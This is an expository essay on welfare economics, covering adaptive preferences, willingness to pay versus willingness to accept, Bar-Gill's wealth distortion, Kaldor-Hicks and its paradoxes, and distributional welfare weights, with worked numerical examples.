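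Adaptation doesn't always make a preference suspect. A person who gives up hope of becoming a dancer and comes to love teaching may be better off in every way. Outsiders can also mistake a constraint for an adaptation. The philosopher Uma Narayan argues that many women who follow restrictive customs see the limits on their lives clearly and are making the best bargain they can. The bed-net trials give this warning some support, because people who would not pay for nets took and used free ones.

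Researchers can check for adaptation by letting people try the alternative and seeing whether they would go back. In Nairobi, people who had used the new stove for a month were willing to pay about as much for it as people with similar original bids who hadn't used it. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the low bids for the stove, but it could matter much more for things that change a person's whole life, such as schooling.

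Nussbaum proposes judging people's lives partly by a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as being able to live in good health. This avoids treating resignation as satisfaction, but it also lets an outsider overrule what someone says she wants.

### Judging welfare when choices conflict

Other economists try to keep relying on choices even when people are inconsistent. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, summarises a method he developed with Antonio Rangel. They separate the options from the conditions of the choice, such as the order in which options appear, which may influence a person but which the analyst considers irrelevant to her welfare. One option counts as better for her than another if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the conditions. This ranking can't contain a cycle. If she ranked tea above coffee, coffee above water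 and water above tea by this rule, she couldn't choose any of them when offered all three.

Suppose a household would pay up to $26 for the stove on credit, but only $24 after a reminder about the repayments. At $20 it would buy the stove with or without the reminder, so the method counts the stove as an improvement. At $30 it would refuse in both cases. At $25 it would buy only without the reminder, so the method doesn't determine whether the stove is an improvement. The household's willingness to pay is therefore a range from $24 to $26. When people's choices are very inconsistent, the range may be too wide to be useful.

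Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst discard choices people made while misunderstanding their options. An analyst who thinks the reminder corrected an oversight will use $24, while one who thinks it pressured the household may prefer $26. But discarding mistakes does not correct for adaptive preferences, because someone who has stopped wanting clean water may understand her options and still refuse it every time.

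To infer welfare from behaviour, an analyst has to decide how to divide up the options, what preferences are about, what rule people use to choose, and how satisfying a preference relates to experience. *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* (Kolmar, 2026) argues that these decisions can't be neutral. People also face options they have never experienced. Kolmar argues that any method precise enough to rank outcomes must rely on claims about what is good for people regardless of their own attitudes. In his view, economists who use such a method are applying an objective standard of welfare but presenting it as deference to people's own views.

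The examples in this section support his claim that the analyst has to make judgements. The choices alone don't show whether the last apple counts as a different option, or whether a reminder counts as a correction. But these judgements may not all be objectivist. An analyst who ignores Romeo's choice because Romeo was misinformed is still trying to serve Romeo's own aims. An analyst who overrules a woman's refusal of clean water because health is good for her, whatever she thinks, applies a standard she may not share.

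In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli defends the idea that welfare consists in getting what one would want if well informed. He answers objections including that nobody can feasibly reconstruct such preferences and that the theory depends on dubious value judgements. Informed preferences are fairly easy to estimate for the stove, because the researchers could measure the savings and ask people who had used it. This is much harder for someone who has never had clean water or been to school, because the experience that would inform her might also change what she cares about.

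## Measuring a benefit by what someone would pay

Suppose a buyer knows what a medicine does, can borrow on fair terms and wants it for herself, so none of the obstacles that lowered bids for stoves and bed nets applies to her. Economists have two ways to express her benefit as a sum of money. The compensating variation is the sum she would have to pay or receive along with a change to be exactly as well off as she was before. The equivalent variation is the sum she would have to pay or receive instead of the change to be exactly as well off as the change would make her. Whether she gains or loses from the change determines how these sums relate to her WTP and her willingness to accept (WTA), which is the least she would take to give something up or go without it.

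| | Compensating variation | Equivalent variation |
|---|---|---|
| She gains something | The most she would pay to get it (WTP) | The least she would take to go without it (WTA) |
| She loses something | The least she would take to give it up (WTA) | The most she would pay to keep it (WTP) |

### Calculating a bid

Let v(w) be the utility a person gets from wealth w, and suppose a good would add g to her utility. The most she would pay, m, is the payment that costs her as much utility as the good adds:

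v(w) − v(w − m) = g.

If v is the natural logarithm, this becomes ln w − ln(w − m) = g. Then (w − m)/w = e^(−g), and

m = w(1 − e^(−g)).

WTP is therefore the person's wealth multiplied by a fraction that depends only on her gain. So in the medicine auction, the buyer with wealth of 10,000 and a gain of 0.2 bids 1,813, and the buyer with wealth of 100,000 and a gain of 0.05 bids 4,877.

The rich buyer could want the dose much less and still win. To beat the poor buyer's bid of 1,813, he has to offer just over 1.8 per cent of his wealth, which he will do for any gain above about 0.018, roughly an eleventh of what she would gain. To beat his bid of 4,877, she would have to gain more than 0.67, over 13 times as much as he does.

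### Consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they paid. If the bidding stopped just above 1,813, the rich buyer's surplus would be about 3,064. For goods that people buy in varying amounts, analysts usually estimate surplus from the area under an ordinary demand curve, which shows how much people buy when every unit sells at the same price.

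Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem, and the Lack of a Unique Objectively Efficient Allocation*, shows why the area under a demand curve is not quite WTP. A shopper has a quarter of a pound of cheese and $1 left for apples, and her utility is the square root of the product of the two amounts. The most she would pay to have a third of a pound of cheese instead (her WTP) is 25 cents, because a third of a pound with 75 cents' worth of apples gives her the same utility as she started with. The area under her demand curve is about 29 cents, or 15 per cent too high, because the curve shows what she would buy if she paid one price for all her cheese. If a seller charged the most she would pay for each piece, she would have less money left and would pay less for the next one. The least she would take to go without the extra cheese (her WTA) is 33 cents, so the area lies between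 her WTP and her WTA.

Marshall knew about this error and thought it negligible for a good such as tea, which takes up little of a person's spending. That is reasonable, but a purchase that is small for a rich household can be large for a poor one. Lozada suggests that "willingness and ability to pay" would be a more accurate name for WTP.

### How closely bids track utility

In *Willingness to Pay* (2021), the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill developed a way to measure how far bids can diverge from utility. He compares a richer and a poorer person and finds the smallest fraction of the poorer person's gain that the richer person can receive and still bid as much. If bids tracked utility perfectly, this fraction would be 1. The distortion is 1 divided by the fraction, or how many times greater the poorer person's gain can be without the poorer person bidding more. In the medicine auction, the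 fraction is about 0.09 and the distortion about 11.

Bar-Gill then uses US wealth figures from 2016, when the median was about $100,000. He compares a person at the 40th percentile, who has about $50,000, with one at the 60th, who has about $170,000. He also compares the 30th percentile, at about $19,000, with the 70th, at about $280,000. He assumes that utility is logarithmic and that nobody will pay so much that they fall below a subsistence level of 13.5 per cent of median wealth. In the table, a gain of 1 equals the gain from rising from subsistence to median wealth.

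| Poorer person's gain | Distortion, 40th and 60th percentiles | Distortion, 30th and 70th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.44 | 14.29 |
| 0.1 | 3.70 | 16.67 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 50 |
| 1 | 8.33 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 142.86 |
| 2 | 16.67 | 200 |

For very small gains, the distortion is the ratio of the two people's wealth, which is 3.4 in one comparison and 14.7 in the other. (The 14.29 is lower only because of rounding.) The distortion grows with the benefit because the poorer person runs out of money. Someone with $19,000 has about $5,500 above subsistence and will offer all of it for any gain above 0.17, so he can't offer more for a gain of 2. The person with $280,000 will offer $5,500 for a gain of about 0.01.

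Bar-Gill uses the same model to adjust bids for wealth. He asks what the poorer person would pay for the same gain if that person had the pair's median wealth, which is the midpoint between their two wealth levels. For people at the 40th and 60th percentiles, an official would multiply the poorer person's willingness to pay by 2.2 for small benefits and by up to 2.64 for large ones. For the 30th and 70th percentiles, the multiplier ranges from 7.85 to 24.64. These multipliers depend on using the midpoint, which is about $150,000 for the second pair. Using the national median of $100,000 instead would reduce the 7.85 multiplier to about 5.3.

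The same adjustment reverses the result of the medicine auction. With 55,000 each, the poor buyer would bid 9,970 and the rich buyer 2,682.

### How much depends on the utility function

To make this correction, an analyst must assume how fast the marginal utility of money falls and assume that it falls in the same way for everyone. Bar-Gill takes his logarithmic function from research on income and happiness. He acknowledges that this requires treating reported happiness as a measure of utility that can be compared between people.

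He also tries a square-root function, under which marginal utility falls more slowly than under logarithmic utility. For people at the 25th and 75th percentiles, who have about $10,000 and $400,000, the distortion is then about 6 for small benefits and 25 for the largest he considers. Under logarithmic utility, it would be about 40 even for small benefits, because one person is 40 times as rich as the other. The distortion is larger if marginal utility falls faster than under logarithmic utility. If it fell with the square of wealth, the distortion for small benefits between the 30th and 70th percentiles would be about 216 instead of 14.7.

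How much this measure favours the rich depends on the utility function the analyst assumes, and that choice can even change who wins the medicine auction. Suppose the poor buyer bids 1,813 and the rich buyer would gain a quarter as much utility from the medicine as she would. He bids 4,877 and wins under logarithmic utility, but bids about 1,500 and loses under square-root utility.

### Who pays for the benefit

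These distortions matter when someone other than the beneficiary pays, as when general taxes fund better schools. Car safety features are different because manufacturers pass at least part of the cost on to car buyers. A poor person's low WTP is then the relevant figure for an official, because it reflects the rent and food that the money would otherwise buy. If an official made the poor buyer take the dose for 3,000, the buyer would gain 0.2 units of utility from the medicine and lose 0.36 from the payment. Sunstein's objection to forcing people to buy a health plan rests on the same reasoning.

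If taxpayers buy the dose, she doesn't have to give up rent or food for it. But her need to pay for both still lowers the amount she says she would pay for the dose, so choosing by individual willingness to pay favours the rich. According to Bar-Gill, the US Department of Transportation places a higher value on time saved by air and high-speed rail passengers than by intercity bus passengers, because the air and rail passengers are richer and will pay more. This makes sense if fares cover the cost of the faster journey, but if general taxes cover it, these values steer public money towards richer travellers.

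Agencies more often use one average willingness to pay for everyone, especially for reductions in the risk of death. When someone other than the beneficiaries pays, this removes the bias toward the rich as long as rich and poor gain about equally from the same benefit. It doesn't help when only some people want the benefit.

When beneficiaries pay, setting the price by the average of what they would pay can seriously harm the poorer ones. Suppose both buyers would gain 0.2 from the dose. The poor buyer would pay up to 1,813 and the rich buyer up to 18,127, so the average is 9,970. A rule that made everyone buy the dose at any price up to that average could leave the poor buyer with 30 of her 10,000.

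Under Bar-Gill's equations, the average willingness to pay is 2.2 to 2.64 times the poorer person's own in his narrower comparison and 7.85 to about 24.6 times in the wider one. His text gives lower figures, such as 9.38 for the largest benefits in the wider comparison, but these don't follow from the equations. Richer people can lose too, because an official who uses the average may reject a safety feature they would gladly pay for.

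Many policies fall between these cases, since parents may pay part of a school's costs and carmakers may absorb part of the cost of a safety feature. Bar-Gill also warns that the tilt toward rich people can grow over time. If officials choose policies that make rich people richer, those people will be willing to pay more for the next policy they want.

### Why people ask for more than they would pay

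The least a person would take to go without a good, a, is the sum that adds as much to her utility as the good would. Under logarithmic utility, ln(w + a) − ln w = g, so

a = w(e^g − 1).

The poor buyer would pay at most 1,813 for the dose but would accept no less than 2,214 to go without it. For the rich buyer, the figures are 4,877 and 5,127. These gaps are income effects. Each unit of money a person pays makes her poorer, so paying the next one lowers her utility by more, while each unit she receives makes her richer, so the next one raises it by less.

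The gap also depends on whether the good has close substitutes, as Hanemann (1991) argued in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. Suppose the dose would add 2 units to the poor buyer's utility. If it is the only dose, she would pay up to 8,647 for it but would accept no less than 63,891 to go without it. If a pharmacy sells the same medicine for 2,000, both figures drop to 2,000, because she has no reason to pay more than the pharmacy charges and could replace her dose if she sold it for that price.

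Experiments fit this pattern. Shogren, Shin and colleagues (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the two sums converged for candy bars and coffee mugs but not for a reduction in health risk, which has no close substitute. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, pooled studies that measured both sums for the same good. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and others that people don't buy in markets. It was also smaller when people had experience valuing the good, and when the procedure gave them a reason to answer truthfully.

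Some experimenters have found a gap between what people would pay and what they would accept even for mugs, which income effects can't explain. If only income effects mattered, someone with 10,000 who would pay 5 for a mug should sell it for 5.0025. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that people in these experiments misunderstood the procedures. But FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry on *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, lists a failed attempt to reproduce their result, in which the gap for mugs remained. Experimental design may still explain part of the gap for public goods, as *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods* argues from a study of wetland conservation in northern Quebec.

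Economists most often explain the gap between selling and buying prices by loss aversion, meaning that a loss lowers a person's utility by more than an equal gain would raise it. Suppose losses count twice as much as gains, and a mug is worth 5 to someone. If she is selling the mug, she counts it as a loss and asks for 10. If she is buying it, she counts the money as a loss and offers only 2.50. The ratio of her asking price to her offer is 4, the square of the weight she puts on losses.

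If this is right, people who are more averse to losses should show larger gaps. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested this with 4,000 US adults in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*. Participants stated buying and selling prices for lottery tickets and made other choices that measured their aversion to risky losses. WTA exceeded WTP in every sample and subgroup, but the gap was not larger for people who were more averse to losses. An earlier study of students and a German study using a physical object had found such a link, so the question remains open. Chapman and colleagues suggest that people may instead be unsure what a ticket is worth to them. A cautious person would then pay no more than the lowest value she thinks plausible and sell for no less than the highest.

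They also found almost no relation between what a person would pay for a lottery ticket and what she would demand to give one up. This casts doubt on using either sum to measure how much a person values something, even among people of equal wealth. But lottery tickets are unfamiliar and cheap compared with a medicine, and people may have a clearer idea of what their health is worth to them.

### When wealth caps the bid

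Income effects matter most for someone poor who needs something badly. The poor buyer can't offer more than 10,000 even if the dose would save her life, and the rich buyer will outbid her for any gain above about 0.105. If she already had the dose, her wealth wouldn't limit what she could ask for giving it up.

The cap on what people can pay is even tighter if they need to keep some money to live on. Under Bar-Gill's assumptions, if a benefit is half as large as the gain from rising from subsistence to median wealth, a person with $19,000 would pay $5,500 for it but would want about $32,600 to go without it, roughly six times as much. A person with $280,000 would pay about $177,000 and want about $481,000, less than three times as much.

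Who ends up with a good can therefore depend on who had it first. Suppose the poor buyer would gain 0.5 from the dose, while the rich buyer still bids 4,877. At auction she would offer 3,935 and lose. If she already owned the dose, she would keep it, because she wouldn't sell it for less than 6,487 and he would pay at most 4,877.

Officials face the same issue when a policy would take something from people who already have a right to it, such as clean water. WTA is then the relevant measure, but Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith report that most researchers who run valuation surveys are reluctant to ask for it. They doubt the answers are reliable and are unsure when to use it. The experiments give some reason for caution, since a high asking price may partly reflect uncertainty. But if researchers ask poor residents what they would pay to keep their water clean, the answers can't exceed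 what the residents can afford, however much they would lose.

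## Adding up money values across rich and poor

Most policies help some people and hurt others, so an official who knows what each person would pay or accept still has to combine the amounts. Before the 1930s, many economists compared people's utilities directly. If a pound adds less to a rich person's utility than to a poor person's, moving it from rich to poor raises total utility. Arthur Pigou and others used this reasoning to argue for redistribution.

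Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that comparisons of different people's satisfaction rest on value judgements, so economists can't present them as scientific findings. Economists can find out which of two things a man prefers by offering him the choice, but no choice he or his neighbour could make would show whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Robbins didn't want people to stop making such comparisons. In 1938 he wrote that governments should treat people as if they were equally capable of satisfaction, but he regarded this as a moral principle.

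Robbins's point holds for purchases, since a record of what someone buys fits any scale of utility equally well. But it left economists with little advice to give. Roy Harrod pointed out in 1938 that, on this view, an economist couldn't even recommend repealing the Corn Laws, Britain's old taxes on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper but cost landlords money, and nobody could show that the gain was greater than the loss.

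### The compensation test

In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor argued that an economist can make the case for a measure by showing that the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The economist doesn't have to show that nobody will suffer. He considered whether the losers should actually receive compensation a political question. John Hicks proposed a companion test of whether the losers could pay the winners to give up the change.

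A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners would be willing to pay more for it than the losers would need to be paid to accept it. It passes Hicks's test if the winners would need to be paid more to give it up than the losers would be willing to pay to stop it. Economists often call either version the Kaldor-Hicks test, and a cost-benefit analysis that adds up everyone's gains and losses in money is meant to apply it.

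If the winners compensate the losers, the change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If they don't, the losers are left worse off. Glick and Lozada compare this to letting someone take a car from a dealer without paying, on the grounds that he could have paid. They also imagine rich drivers and poor pedestrians who both want the right of way at a crossing. The drivers would outbid the pedestrians, so a judge who follows the test gives the drivers the right of way, and the pedestrians get no compensation.

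Some defenders reply that the losers in one decision will be the winners in another, so everyone gains in the long run. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson answer that the losses won't even out if the test favours the same people each time. For example, they won't even out in disputes between rich drivers and poor pedestrians, though they may well do so between neighbours of similar wealth.

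### A change and its reversal can both pass

Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that the test can give contradictory results. Suppose Ana and Ben live on fruit from a garden. Ana likes one apple as much as two bananas, so she scores each apple 2 and each banana 1. Ben likes one banana as much as two apples, so he scores each banana 2 and each apple 1. The scores rank each person's own options and don't compare Ana with Ben. A new planting scheme would replace some apples with bananas and change who gets what.

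| | Ana has | Ben has | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scheme | 4 apples | 8 apples, 6 bananas | 8 | 20 |
| New scheme | 6 apples, 8 bananas | 4 bananas | 20 | 8 |

Under the new scheme, Ana could give Ben six of her bananas. He would then have ten and score 20, as before, while she would score 14, more than her original 8. The new scheme therefore passes Kaldor's test.

Now suppose the new scheme is in place and someone proposes going back. Ben would gain, and he could give Ana six of his eight apples. She would then have ten and score 20, the same as under the new scheme, while he would score 14 instead of 8. So going back passes the test too. Each time, the winner ends up with plenty of the fruit that the loser likes more, and so can compensate the loser and still be better off.

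Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This rule would reject the new scheme, but it doesn't always rank more than two options consistently. Glick and Lozada note that it can rank B above A, C above B, D above C, and A above D.

The contradictions are even easier to produce if nothing new is grown and compensation can take any form. Suppose Ana has six bananas and Ben has six apples, so each scores 6. Ben steals five of the bananas. The theft passes Kaldor's test because Ana could then be given all the apples and Ben all the bananas, and each would score 12. Returning the bananas also passes, because the theft leaves Ana with a score of 1 and Ben with 16, and the fruit could be redivided to give them 2 and 17. Glick and Lozada show that, for any two divisions of a fixed stock of goods, moving from either one to the other passes the test if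 both divisions allow a trade that would benefit everyone.

Kaldor's test compares what people could arrange after a change with what they had before it. It therefore counts the gains from Ana and Ben swapping fruit as gains from the theft, even though they could have swapped without it.

Reversals can also occur when an analyst measures gains in money. Lozada describes a shopper who buys less cheese as she gets richer. She might pay 35 cents for a price cut but accept 25 cents to give it up once she has it. If the extra cheese costs society 30 cents, cutting the price and raising it again each appear to produce a gain of 5 cents.

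For most goods, people ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which leads to the opposite problem. If the poor buyer would gain 0.5 from the dose of medicine, neither buyer would pay enough to get it from the other, so Kaldor's test supports leaving it with whoever has it.

### When the sum is positive but nobody can compensate

Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that a positive sum of people's compensating variations doesn't guarantee that the winners could compensate the losers, although analysts usually take it to mean that. Paying the compensation can change the prices at which the analyst valued it.

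Suppose the garden now produces 12 apples and 12 bananas. Ana has six apples, and Ben has the other six apples and all 12 bananas, so she scores 12 and he scores 30. Officials then move six apples and six bananas from Ben to Ana. She now has 12 apples and six bananas, and he has six bananas. Since Ana has both fruits and likes an apple twice as much as a banana, the market price settles at 2 for an apple and 1 for a banana.

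At these prices, Ana's fruit is worth 30. Buying enough fruit to get back to her original score would cost 12, so her compensating variation is a gain of 18. Ben's fruit is worth 6, and he would need 15 bananas, costing 15, to get back to his original score, so his compensating variation is a loss of 9. The total is a gain of 9.

But Ana can't compensate Ben and still come out ahead. He would need 15 bananas, and the garden has only 12. If she gave him all 12, he would still need six apples, which would leave her with the six she started with. Compensating Ben with bananas looks cheap only because their price doesn't yet reflect his demand for them. Moving the fruit back to Ben also appears to produce a gain of 9 at the prices that would follow, so an analyst who relied on the sum would keep recommending that each move be reversed.

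Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) explain in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations* that when a government can make lump-sum transfers (payments that don't depend on what people do), a positive sum is necessary but not sufficient for compensation to be possible. The sum can give contradictory rankings unless households have almost identical preferences. As Glick and Lozada put it, everyone would have to divide an extra dollar between goods in the same way.

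Some economists have tried to fix the measure. *The Use of the Compensation Principle in Evaluating the Efficiency Costs* concludes that the correct test is a weighted average of households' compensation, which generally depends on who gains and who loses. Johansson and Kriström (2022), in *The Boadway Paradox Revisited*, calculate the sum for a market in which people have received compensation, and report that it then has the right sign. In the garden, an apple would then cost 1 and a banana 2. All the fruit would be worth 36, and restoring both people to their original scores would also cost 36, so nothing would be left over.

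This can matter a great deal for a tariff or a tax reform, which works by changing prices, but it matters little for a project too small to affect them, such as a footbridge.

### What a competitive market maximises

Even when compensation is possible, adding up money favours people with more of it. Takashi Negishi's work in 1960 makes it possible to say by how much. Suppose a planner divides a fixed stock of goods so as to maximise a weighted sum of two people's utilities,

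α₁u₁ + α₂u₂.

At the best division, the planner can't raise the total by moving a little of any good from one person to the other. An extra unit of good j must therefore add the same amount to the total whoever receives it. Call that amount pⱼ, and let MUᵢⱼ be the utility that person i gets from one more unit of good j. Then

αᵢ × MUᵢⱼ = pⱼ.

In a competitive market, each person buys a good until one more unit adds only as much utility as the money it costs. If λᵢ is person i's marginal utility of money and pⱼ is now the market price,

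MUᵢⱼ = λᵢ × pⱼ.

Both conditions hold for the same division of goods if αᵢ = 1/λᵢ. If extra units of goods add less and less utility, that division also gives the highest possible weighted total. So the market produces the division that a planner would choose if they weighted each person's utility by the inverse of that person's marginal utility of money.

Under logarithmic utility, this makes each person's weight equal to their wealth. The two buyers of the medicine have weights of 10,000 and 100,000, or 1 to 10. Multiplying their gains of 0.2 and 0.05 by these weights gives 2,000 and 5,000, close to their bids of 1,813 and 4,877. (The figures would match almost exactly if the dose cost a tiny part of each buyer's wealth.)

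The ratio of 1 to 10 depends on using the same utility function for both buyers, so Robbins could say it has no scientific meaning. But if utilities are comparable and money matters less to the rich, an unweighted sum of money gives more weight to a rich person's utility. Some governments use explicit weights to undo this.

Analysts who reject comparisons between people still make them when they add up money. Lozada quotes Peter Hammond and Marc Fleurbaey, who point out that treating every dollar alike puts the same value on a rich man's slightly better wine as on medicine for a poor woman's child. Most analysts who make this comparison wouldn't defend it if someone described it to them that way.

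### One market demand, several populations

Economists often treat all the buyers in a market as one representative consumer and use that imaginary consumer's gains to measure everyone's welfare. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) shows how inaccurate this measure can be. It studies people whose preferences are homothetic, meaning that each person divides spending between goods in the same proportions whatever their income.

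Edmund Eisenberg proved in 1961 that the total demand of such people matches that of a single consumer as long as incomes stay fixed. That consumer behaves as if maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, with each person's weight equal to their share of total income. If the medicine buyers' budgets equal their wealth, the weights are again 1 to 10. A change in income shares therefore changes this consumer's tastes, even if each person's own tastes stay the same.

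Sandomirskiy and Ushchev then consider a market in which people spend a total of 1 on one good and 2 on another, whatever the prices. A tariff raises the price of the first good from 1 to 32 and lowers the price of the second from 64 to 32. At least two populations would produce this demand:

- Everyone has the same tastes and spends a third of their income on the first good. Measured by the equivalent variation, the tariff costs them 1.5 in total, or half their income.
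- One person has an income of 1 and buys only the first good, while another has 2 and buys only the second. The first person loses about 0.97 and the second gains 2, so the total is a gain of about 1.03. (The paper prints 63/32 for this total, but its formula gives 33/32.)

No record of total sales could distinguish these populations, so the record can't show whether the tariff raises or lowers the sum of people's gains. It also can't show who gains. In the second population, the first person can buy only a thirty-second of what they bought before, while the second person can buy twice as much. With logarithmic utility, the first person loses 3.47 units and the second gains 0.69, so total utility falls even though the total money value rises. A machine-learning model fitted to many people's pooled choices can hide disagreements in a similar way.

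The problem is much smaller when prices change little. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's formula implies that if no price changes by more than 10 per cent, the highest and lowest possible totals differ by at most about 0.5 per cent of income. They also show that calculating the equivalent variation for a representative consumer always gives the lowest total consistent with the demand. They suggest this may be why recent studies have found such small gains from international trade.

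### Posner and Dworkin on wealth as a goal

Some scholars have defended unweighted sums as a moral standard. In 1979 the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that judges should decide cases to maximise society's wealth. He defined wealth as the value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for it or, if they already own it, what they would accept to give it up.

Posner thought maximising wealth was better than maximising utility, partly because it requires people to back their wants with money. A utilitarian rule gives a thief a claim to a necklace if he would enjoy it more than its owner, while Posner's rule requires him to be willing to pay for it, and most people get money by producing things that others want. Posner also argued that people would agree in advance to rules that maximise wealth. Drivers, for example, would accept an accident law that sometimes left them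 uncompensated if it lowered the overall cost of insurance and accidents.

Glick and Lozada discuss another case Posner considered, which is much like the medicine auction. A poor family needs a scarce pituitary extract so that their child will grow normally, but a rich man outbids them because he wants to grow a giant gerbil. Posner replied that charity might help the family, though he conceded that people tend to give less to charity than would be best. He also argued that letting the highest bidder win might eventually lead to more and cheaper extract. This second argument is better, and is essentially Hayek's, but the added supply helps the child only if the price falls far enough and soon enough.

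Ronald Dworkin argued in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) that an increase in a society's wealth is not in itself an improvement. Suppose Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensation. Society is now $1 wealthier by Posner's definition, but Dworkin denied that it was better in any respect. In a second version, Derek is poor and ill, and the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 on the small chance that he might read it one day. The forced transfer still increases wealth, though it makes Derek much worse off and barely helps Amartya.

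The first version is a strong objection to valuing wealth for its own sake. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that rules which increase wealth usually make people better off, because courts seldom take books from one person to give to another. The second version shows that the weaker claim fails when the losers are much poorer than the winners. Posner later shifted his position, writing in *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990) that the best argument for maximising wealth was pragmatic.

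### Leaving redistribution to taxes

A more practical defence of unweighted sums doesn't treat wealth as valuable in itself. In 1994 Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that governments should choose legal rules for efficiency and help the poor through taxes and transfers. Suppose income tax takes 30 of every 100 a person earns, and a court rule that makes richer people pay higher damages takes 1 more on average. The rule discourages work about as much as a tax of 31 per cent would. It also distorts the behaviour the court is trying to regulate, for instance by making rich drivers too cautious and poor drivers not cautious enough. A government could drop the rule, raise the tax to 31 per cent and give the poor the same help without distorting that behaviour.

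The argument also applies to the medicine. If officials give their only dose to the poor buyer, she gains 0.2. If they instead give it to the rich buyer and transfer 3,000 from him to her, she gains 0.26 and he gains about 0.02 after paying. Both would prefer the second arrangement. If she had been given the dose, she would gladly have sold it to him for 3,000, and an official who stopped the sale would have left both of them worse off by their own standards.

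But she is better off only if she gets the money. If officials give the dose to the rich buyer because he bid more and leave the transfer to someone else, who never makes it, she gets nothing. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow raised this objection in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), arguing that many efficient policies favour rich people because they are willing to pay more, and that legislatures often don't raise taxes or transfers to make up for it. Blackorby and Donaldson, quoted by Lozada, similarly say that transfers always have costs and that governments can't be relied on to distribute income fairly.

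Trade policy gives some evidence for Liscow's view. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that extra government transfers replaced only a small part of the income lost in the parts of the United States most exposed to Chinese imports.

Kaplow and Shavell's supporters can reply that if voters don't want to help the poor through taxes, they may also cut taxes or benefits to offset any help that comes through legal rules. This may happen with a large, visible programme, but it seems less likely with the thousands of smaller decisions agencies make about roads, clean air and safety. A legislature that doesn't notice when such a decision harms the poor probably won't notice when one helps them either. For those decisions, an official who uses unweighted sums should be able to name the tax or benefit that will compensate the people who lose.

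## Weighting money values to correct for income

An official who doesn't expect a legislature to compensate the losers can correct for income within the analysis. She first divides the people a policy affects into income groups and estimates how much money each group gains or loses. She then multiplies each amount by a welfare weight,

weight = (group income / median income)^(−η),

and adds up the results. The exponent η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which is the percentage by which the marginal utility of money falls when income rises by one per cent. If η is 0, every weight is 1 and the result is the ordinary unweighted sum. If η is 1, the weight is inversely proportional to income, as under logarithmic utility.

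Suppose a new bus lane would save time worth 1 million to passengers on half the median income, and would cost drivers on twice the median income 1.5 million. The unweighted sum is a loss of 0.5 million. With η at 1, the passengers have a weight of 2 and the drivers 0.5, so the gain counts as 2 million and the loss as 0.75 million. The result is a net gain of 1.25 million, and any η above about 0.3 would also give a net gain.

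### Weighting the two bids

The same formula works for the medicine auction if wealth replaces income. The reference level here is 55,000, the midpoint of the two buyers' wealth. A different level would change both weights in the same proportion, so it wouldn't affect the comparison. With η at 1, the poor buyer's weight is 5.5 and the rich buyer's is 0.55. Their weighted bids are 9,970 and 2,682, the same as with Bar-Gill's adjustment. Her weighted bid is about 3.7 times his, while she would gain 4 times as much utility from the dose.

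The small error arises because the weight values every unit of money at the marginal utility of the first one. The poor buyer offers so much of her wealth that giving up the last units would reduce her utility noticeably more than giving up the first. The weight therefore values her bid at 0.181 units of utility, although the dose would add 0.2. The rich buyer offers a much smaller share of his wealth, so the weighted value of his bid is only slightly too low, at 0.0488 instead of 0.05. If both gains were a hundredth as large, the weighted ratio would be 3.997. The formula is therefore accurate for a small benefit, such as a few minutes off a journey, but less accurate for one that someone would spend much of their wealth on.

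With η at 1.4, the poor buyer's weighted bid is 9.3 times the rich buyer's. Her money now counts 25 times as much as his instead of 10 times, because the formula assumes that marginal utility falls faster than it does for these two people. This is clearly an error only because the example stipulates logarithmic utility. If η really were 1.4, a poor buyer who made the same bid would gain 10.4 times as much as her rich counterpart, and the estimate of 9.3 would be only slightly too low.

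The choice of η matters less for deciding who should get the dose, because the poor buyer's weighted bid is higher at any η above about 0.43.

### Estimating η

Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated η in 2008 from surveys of how happy or satisfied people said they were. If average happiness rises as much between incomes of 10,000 and 20,000 as between 20,000 and 40,000, η is 1. If the second doubling adds only about 81 per cent as much as the first, η is 1.3. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives 1.3 as Layard, Mayraz and Nickell's estimate.

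This method assumes that a step from 7 to 8 on the scale means as much as a step from 4 to 5, and that rich and poor people use the scale in the same way. If people are reluctant to give themselves a 10, reported happiness will level off at high incomes even if utility doesn't, and the estimate of η will be too high. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, adds that reported happiness is lowest in the middle of life, when the value people put on reducing their risk of death is highest. These patterns suggest that happiness surveys and willingness to pay measure different things. A tired parent of young children, for example, may report low happiness but have strong reasons to stay alive.

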